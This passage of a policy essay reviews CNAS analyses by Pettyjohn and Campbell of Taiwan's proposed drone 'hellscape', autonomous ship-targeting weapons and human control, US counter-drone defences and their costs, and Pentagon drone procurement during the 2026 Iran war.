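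Drones are better value than Harpoon missiles if they cost less than about $220,000 each, because a Harpoon costs about $1.4 million and replacing one takes roughly six drones in this calculation. Most public estimates of the price of Shahed-type drones are far lower. Disabling those 140 ships with drones alone would take 5,600 drones, and few of the ships would sink. It therefore makes sense for Taiwan to use drones to supplement a missile stock that it can't quickly enlarge.

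### Can Taiwan build enough?

The February report puts Taiwan's output at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a goal of 180,000 a year by 2028. Pettyjohn and Campbell's March article gives roughly 10,000, with the same goal. To reach it in two years, Taiwan would have to more than quadruple production each year. The recommendations grew from "tens of thousands" of drones in the report to "hundreds of thousands" of uncrewed systems for Taiwan in the article.

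Both texts compare this with Ukraine, which they say makes 200,000 drones a month, or "roughly 4.5 million in 2025". These figures don't match, since 200,000 a month is 2.4 million a year. The yearly figure is closer to the estimates of Zagorodnyuk and the Australian Army Research Centre. The monthly one comes from a July 2025 news story and may be out of date. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* gives a projected capacity of 7 million for 2026, though actual output may be lower. Even on the lowest of these figures, Ukraine makes more than 200 times as many drones as Taiwan.

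Taiwan's drones are expensive because its manufacturers avoid Chinese parts. Pettyjohn and Campbell want the government to buy more of them, which would give companies a reason to expand. President Lai's proposed special defence budget is NT$1.25 trillion, of which about NT$900 billion would go to American weapons and NT$300 billion to Taiwanese ones.

Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, doubts that Taiwan will make the change. In the Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*, he argues that the armed forces buy jets and submarines partly to show that Taiwan is a sovereign state. The party that controls the legislature also disagrees with the president's party about whether China is a real threat. Hutto thinks the public would reject militarizing the island, and he concludes that Taiwan still needs a firm American commitment.

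Hutto assumes that drones would come at the expense of the existing arsenal. Pettyjohn said on the podcast that Taiwan should keep some conventional forces, and drones are cheap enough to leave money for them. Hutto's point about the legislature is harder to answer, because any shift in spending needs its approval. Pettyjohn and Campbell also concede that their plan covers only a large invasion, not the lower-level threats that Taiwan faces more often.

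### Why the weapons would find their own targets

Targeting a particular ship with a missile requires tracking the ship in real time and sending its position over a long-range link. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect heavy jamming of communications and GPS, and write that Taiwan "should not count on" having the means to do this.

Their plan therefore relies much less on the network. High-altitude drones or balloons over Taiwan would report the fleet's rough position, speed and direction. Crews would launch the weapons towards that area, and the weapons would use their own sensors to attack "any ship that they encounter". The report mentions kill boxes (set areas in which a weapon may attack) only for drone boats, while the March article applies them to all the weapons in the outer layer. These weapons don't have to communicate with each other, so even hundreds of them would not be a swarm in the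 strict sense.

The drones used farther from shore would be autonomous weapons that choose their own targets, since the people launching them would never see the ships they hit. Closer to shore, a soldier would pick out each landing craft, and the FPV drones would need to guide themselves only in the final approach.

Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that the cameras and recognition software used in Ukraine would work over open water, so they propose giving the hellscape's aerial drones a small radar that would lock on to any ship. Horowitz's point that warships are comparatively easy for software to recognize therefore wouldn't apply to these drones. Underwater drones could be more selective. Some might identify a ship by its magnetic or acoustic signature, and others might let the first few ships pass to raise the chance of hitting a more valuable one.

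### Human control and civilian ships

Commanders would still decide that an invasion had begun, draw the kill box and order the launch. Each weapon would then choose which ship to attack. The report doesn't say who may open a kill box, how long it stays open or whether anyone could recall a weapon. A recall order probably wouldn't get through the jammed links.

Besides warships, the weapons would encounter civilian vessels that China plans to requisition to carry troops and supplies, and maritime militia boats that would mix with the fleet and use radar reflectors to draw fire. Mark Montgomery, a retired American rear admiral, told the Irregular Warfare Podcast that he expected "hundreds to low thousand vessels", most of them militia boats carrying a platoon each. Even if all 140 of China's large warships took part, ten random hits on a fleet of 1,000 vessels would strike only one or two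 of them on average. That doesn't bother Montgomery, who would use cheap weapons against almost every vessel.

Many of these vessels would be lawful targets. Under the law of naval warfare, a merchant ship generally loses its protection if it carries enemy troops or sails in convoy with enemy warships. The harder cases are a fishing boat that hasn't fled, a neutral freighter, a hospital ship, or a vessel picking up survivors. A radar that locks on to any ship can't tell these from a troop carrier. Pettyjohn and Campbell write in one place of striking "any and all Chinese vessels" and elsewhere of striking any ship at all, but the radar couldn't tell a Chinese vessel from a foreign one either.

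Neither the February report nor the March article discusses the law of war or whether a person should approve each attack. Pettyjohn seems to have made no explicit public statement on how much human control such weapons need. Her recommendations show that she accepts autonomous attacks on ships in a set area during an invasion, but not what she thinks of other uses, such as weapons that hunt people on land. The report cites a book on autonomous weapons by Paul Scharre, her colleague at CNAS, but only for types and degrees of autonomy, and his opinions are not evidence of hers. Directive 3000.09 applies to the Pentagon but not to Taiwan.

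The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* calls fully autonomous weapons "necessary" to an American defence of the island because they can complete a mission where communication is impossible. Naval mines are a precedent because they have long sunk whatever set them off. A 1907 Hague convention requires states to warn shipping about minefields as soon as military needs permit. Taiwan could similarly announce its kill boxes and tell ships to leave. This would put fewer innocent ships at risk, though a ship that stayed wouldn't automatically become a lawful target.

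*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, warns that targeting software can be confidently wrong in surroundings unlike those it trained on. That matters less for a radar that doesn't distinguish between ships. The paper's warning that enemies will learn to deceive autonomous weapons applies more to this plan, because a reflector on a cheap boat could attract a drone meant for a destroyer. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that some drones will be wasted this way in return for weapons that work without a communications link.

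Putting a person back in charge of each attack might not help much. ARI argues that supervisors with little time tend to approve whatever the machine proposes, and an officer with minutes to clear 150 weapons could hardly examine each target. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also examines whether the people involved can exercise the judgement that the law of armed conflict requires.

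DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for "meaningful human control" of the Pentagon's AI. If Taiwan adopted that standard for the outer layer, people would have to exercise most of the control before launch, by limiting where and when a weapon may attack and which kinds of ship it may target. Signature matching, which Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest for underwater drones, is one way to limit the kinds of ship. But it would let some troop-carrying boats through, which Taiwan would be reluctant to accept in the first hours of an invasion.

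## US forces: drone defence and the Pentagon's pace on drones and AI

American forces helping to defend Taiwan would come under drone attack, and Pettyjohn thinks they are badly prepared for it. She and Campbell made that case in *Countering the Swarm*, which covers US forces overseas and the smaller classes of drone, from quadcopters up to the Shahed-136. It excludes bases in the United States, where several agencies share responsibility and rules limit how troops may engage a drone.

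### Why no single defence is enough

Every way of finding small drones misses some of them. Air defence radars often miss small drones and give away their own position when they transmit. Radio-frequency detectors pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, so they don't detect a Shahed flying a preprogrammed route. Microphones have a short range, and cameras work badly in fog. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend combining these sensors, so that a cheap one raises the alarm and a camera or radar confirms the target.

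The counter-drone weapons also have weaknesses. Jammers work well against commercial quadcopters but not against drones that need no radio link. The heat-seeking Stinger missile works poorly against small electric drones because their motors give off little heat. A laser costs little per shot, but it has to hold its beam on one drone at a time, and dust or humidity weakens the beam. High-power microwave weapons can disable the electronics of many small drones at once, but they reach only a few kilometres, which leaves no time to try anything else if they fail. They may also damage friendly electronics.

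Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore want several layers of defence, with fighters and long-range missiles farthest out and microwaves last. If layers failed independently, two that each stop 80 percent of drones would let through only 4 in 100. But they often don't fail independently. For example, a drone that flies below a radar's view is hidden from every weapon that relies on that radar. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore also want passive defences, such as bunkers, hangars, nets and decoys, to limit the damage when a drone gets through.

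### Eight bases under attack

The report's best evidence comes from one Army unit, the 2nd Brigade Combat Team of the 10th Mountain Division, which guarded eight bases in the Middle East. Between 18 October 2023 and 7 February 2024, it shot down 93 of about 115 drones launched by Iranian-backed militias. Most of the soldiers who shot them down were not air defence specialists. They had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect each drone, decide that it was hostile and fire, all manually.

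US forces had little time to respond because most of their radars could detect drones only within four miles. A Shahed-136 flies at about 115 miles an hour, so it covers four miles in roughly two minutes, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. A newer radar with a range of 12 miles gives about six minutes. Forces at Al-Asad Airbase in Iraq, which had the newer radar and flat ground around it, stopped 39 drones in a row.

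The militias planned their attacks well, flying some drones less than 100 feet above the ground and others along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing. At first, standing procedure required soldiers to identify a drone by its appearance or electronic signature before firing. One soldier remarked that if you waited to see it on camera you would "see it all the way to the crash". The brigade switched to a looser rule that let crews shoot down an object if it was somewhere no American aircraft should be and was heading for the base at the speed and height of a known enemy drone.

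This success came against small attacks, usually of one or two drones. The largest consisted of five Shahed-136s, 15 minutes apart. Even so, the soldiers had to move scarce Coyote interceptors between bases almost daily. On 28 January 2024 a single Shahed-101 hit living quarters at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and injuring 40. The radar had detected it, but the crew dismissed the signal as too far away, too slow, or "possibly birds or trash".

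### The Red Sea and the cost of a shot

The Navy had better equipment. Between November 2023 and January 2025, American ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 drones launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls part of Yemen. No Houthi weapon directly damaged an American warship. The Navy also learned quickly, cutting the time it needed to analyse an engagement from nearly 40 days to 48 hours.

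But the Navy fired over a billion dollars' worth of interceptors, including 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles, and the Navy secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low". That total includes missiles fired at ballistic and cruise missiles as well as drones. Navy doctrine also raised the cost, because ships fire their longest-range weapon first, to leave time for another attempt, and generally use about two interceptors for each incoming missile.

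Pettyjohn and Campbell put a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000, so 100 of them cost $2 million to $5 million. Firing one interceptor at each would cost the following:

| Interceptor | Price of one | Price of 100 | Multiple of the drones' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| APKWS guided rocket | $24,900 | $2.49 million | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Coyote | $126,500 | $12.65 million | 2.5 to 6.3 |
| SM-6 missile | $5.95 million | $595 million | 119 to 298 |

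Guns can be even cheaper. The land-based Phalanx fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at $80 each, so a one-second burst costs $4,000 to $6,000. But it protects only a small area.

The table assumes that every shot hits. If the defender fires twice at each drone, the cost doubles. The table also leaves out the cost of launchers, radars and crews. This omission matters most for the APKWS, because the Air Force fires it from fighters that are expensive to fly.

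The cost comparison's larger omission is the value of what the interceptor protects. A destroyer costs about $2 billion, so an SM-6 pays for itself if it removes a 0.3 percent chance of losing the ship, even before counting the sailors. Navy leaders make a similar point when they call the cost comparison secondary, and they are right about a single engagement. Over a long campaign, however, the number of missiles matters more than their price, because a ship can't easily reload its missile tubes at sea and an SM-6 fired at a drone can't be used against a ballistic missile. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that the Navy consider using cheaper, shorter-range weapons against drones first, which would save missiles but leave less time to recover from a miss.

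### The exercise against China

The tabletop exercise was set on the 42nd day of a war over Taiwan, when both sides had used up most of their best missiles. Three teams of American planners each faced six scripted Chinese attacks, half of them on Marines on the Japanese island of Yonaguni and half on air bases on Mindanao in the Philippines.

Yonaguni covers less than 11 square miles, so the Marines' positions could protect one another, and the teams had ample defences for the first two attacks. The third attack was a swarm of about 220 FPV drones. The Mindanao bases were about 100 miles apart, and the teams didn't have enough equipment to cover them all. This is a problem for American strategy, which relies on spreading forces out so that China can't destroy them together. Each new site needs its own radars, guns and interceptors, and someone has to resupply it with ammunition while under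 fire.

The exercise is stronger evidence of that geographic problem than of China's ability to win, because the organizers scripted the attacks and no Chinese team had to solve its own supply problems.

### What AI would leave for the operator to do

Pettyjohn and Campbell think crews working by hand would fail against larger attacks. On the Army's bases, radar software from the 1990s required as many as 14 menu selections and clicks before a crew could fire, and soldiers had to watch several separate screens. Pettyjohn and Campbell want software that merges data from all the sensors into one picture, helps identify threats, and recommends which weapon should engage which drone. Forces in the Red Sea already had part of this in the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled military data platform that combined ship and aircraft radar data for several headquarters, but with a delay.

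The paper doesn't specify whether a person should still approve every shot. With one or two drones, an operator could check the software's identification before firing. One of the attacks on Mindanao involved 30 drones launched at once. If they arrived together, a single operator with two minutes to respond would have four seconds for each. For the 220 drones at Yonaguni, the operator would have about half a second for each.

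At that speed, people would again have to exercise most of their control beforehand. They would set the area, speeds and heights within which the system may fire and, as with the Phalanx, decide when to switch it to automatic. Software could apply the brigade's looser identification rule.

Drone defence is easier to automate than the weapons in the Taiwan plan, because destroying an incoming drone normally kills nobody. The serious danger is mistaking a friendly aircraft for a drone. During the Red Sea campaign American forces shot down one of their own F/A-18 fighters, and at Tower 22 an American drone was landing when the Shahed arrived. Faster software could help forces avoid both firing on friendly aircraft and mistaking an enemy drone for a friendly one if it had the locations of friendly aircraft, but without them it would make forces fire on friendly aircraft sooner.

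### Why the Pentagon buys slowly

Pettyjohn and Campbell write that spending "more than doubled" over the decade from 2015 to 2025, but their budget figures, $4.8 billion and $7.4 billion, show an increase of about 54 percent. The totals also include expensive missile defences that would be a poor choice for shooting down a quadcopter. In the peak year, 2018, the Pentagon spent over $11 billion, of which $2 billion went to the Army's Patriot system and $1.3 billion to the Navy's SM-3.

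Army spending on purpose-built defences against small drones fell from $302 million in 2019 to about $70 million in 2020 and 2021, when fewer drones were attacking American troops, and rose to $760 million after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Army bought only 172 Coyotes in 2022 and 203 in 2023, but more than 500 in each of the next two years. Its planned counter-drone batteries would each have 15 to 20 launchers holding four Coyotes apiece, so a battery could fire 60 to 80 Coyotes before reloading, too few for a raid by 100 drones.

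The US has spent $3.3 billion on lasers and microwaves in ten years, but no system has reached full operational deployment. The Army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East in 2024, and soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. The Army had spent only about $80 million on its microwave programme, which did well in a trial in the Philippines in May 2025. Pettyjohn and Campbell would consider moving money from lasers to microwaves if further tests go well.

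The Pentagon has also struggled to buy attack drones quickly. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in combat within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Pettyjohn gave her fullest explanation of this slowness in an August 2026 NPR interview, *Why does the U.S. military seem stymied in the war with Iran?* She said the Pentagon usually asks for a better version of something it already owns, and the services protect spending on ships, aircraft and tanks by buying less ammunition and promising to buy more the next year. Manufacturers won't expand for a customer that may order nothing in the following budget. American companies also have to avoid Chinese parts, so their small drones tend to be worse and more expensive.

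Washington has tightened that last constraint. A recent law had in effect barred the leading Chinese drone companies from selling in the United States, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in March. An executive order of 20 July calls for rules requiring defence contractors to trace their parts to the raw materials, according to DroneLife (2026). Such rules may eventually reduce dependence on China, but they won't make drones cheaper soon.

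### Her warning and the Iran war

Pettyjohn and Campbell's *America Isn’t Ready for a Drone War*, published by CNAS on 12 February 2026, warned that enemies might overwhelm American defences with large numbers of drones or attack bases secretly, as Ukraine had done in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025. Ukraine hid small drones in trucks, drove them near Russian air bases and hit bombers parked in the open. Bombers left outside are vulnerable to such attacks however good an air force's long-range radars are. The worry persisted that autumn, when Feldstein (2026), in *Why the Pentagon Was So Spooked About the B–1 Bombers in England*, linked alarm over the American aircraft there to the spread of military technology.

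The war with Iran began sixteen days after the February warning. In March, Pettyjohn and her colleague Philip Sheers called the campaign "a striking tactical and operational success" in CNAS's *Can the United States Sustain Its War Against Iran?* (2026). They also reported that the Army was using Coyotes faster than industry could supply them, and that in the previous year the Pentagon had bought just 340 APKWS rounds designed to shoot down drones. They thought hardened shelters might well have prevented the American deaths at a base in Kuwait.

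By the summer she was more pessimistic. In July she was the guest on the economics podcast The Indicator, in an episode CNAS lists as "Why the US Is Losing the Drone War". In August she told NPR that American forces had essentially left their large bases in Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates after repeated attacks, and that Iran could probably rearm faster than the United States. She said stocks of the best interceptors would take two or three years to recover.

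Iran used ballistic missiles as well as drones, so drones alone can't explain the empty bases. The war still supports much of *Countering the Swarm*, especially what it says about cheap interceptors and shelters, but it offers less support for the report's emphasis on autonomous swarms. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told a panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran* that Iran had used thousands of cheap drones which, as far as anyone could tell, had no AI. Pettyjohn and Campbell had judged existing defences sufficient against "modest numbers" of Shaheds, but Iran launched enough to exceed that limit.

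In the war, the United States also lost more than a quarter of its large Reaper drones, which cost up to $50 million each, according to Semafor's *US develops cheaper drones in arms shift* (2026).

### The Pentagon's answer, and the risks of haste

The Pentagon has had real successes. Boot (2026) notes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month of the war, with little risk to American personnel. Pettyjohn agrees that the military is moving towards cheaper drone defences. She considers fighters armed with guided rockets one of the most useful, although they depend on vulnerable bases. The US also used the LUCAS, a cheap American kamikaze drone, in combat for the first time during the war.

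Money is no longer the obvious obstacle. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the 2027 budget request included $54 billion for "drone dominance" (NPR, *War by remote control, how drones changed modern warfare*). In July 2026 the Pentagon announced two agreements for directed-energy weapons that could attack drone swarms (Brest, 2026, *Catching up on the Pentagon's latest drone moves*).

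Hegseth created a task force in August 2025 to field drone defences rapidly. A year later it still had "a ton of work to do", according to Vincent (2026), in *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force*. He issued a directive in October 2026, and a spokesperson said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. In November he issued a corrected copy of guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. These steps change budgets and procedures, but it is still unclear how many additional defences have reached the troops.

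Some of Pettyjohn's own evidence is a good argument against simply going faster. The prototypes the brigade received in the Middle East had easily beaten imitation drones in American tests, but all of them failed against real ones. Every successful interception came from established weapons. In February 2026, confusion between the Pentagon and the aviation authorities over a laser test near El Paso, Texas, led to the longest airspace closure since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite the episode as a sign of unpreparedness, but it also shows the risk of bringing a new weapon into shared airspace before the agencies have agreed on how to use it.

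Pettyjohn wants the Pentagon to buy systems faster and test them harder. These goals can conflict for a new laser or an AI system that recommends targets. The conflict is much smaller for guns, guided rockets and Coyote interceptors, which have already shot down drones in combat, and for concrete shelters, which need no software.
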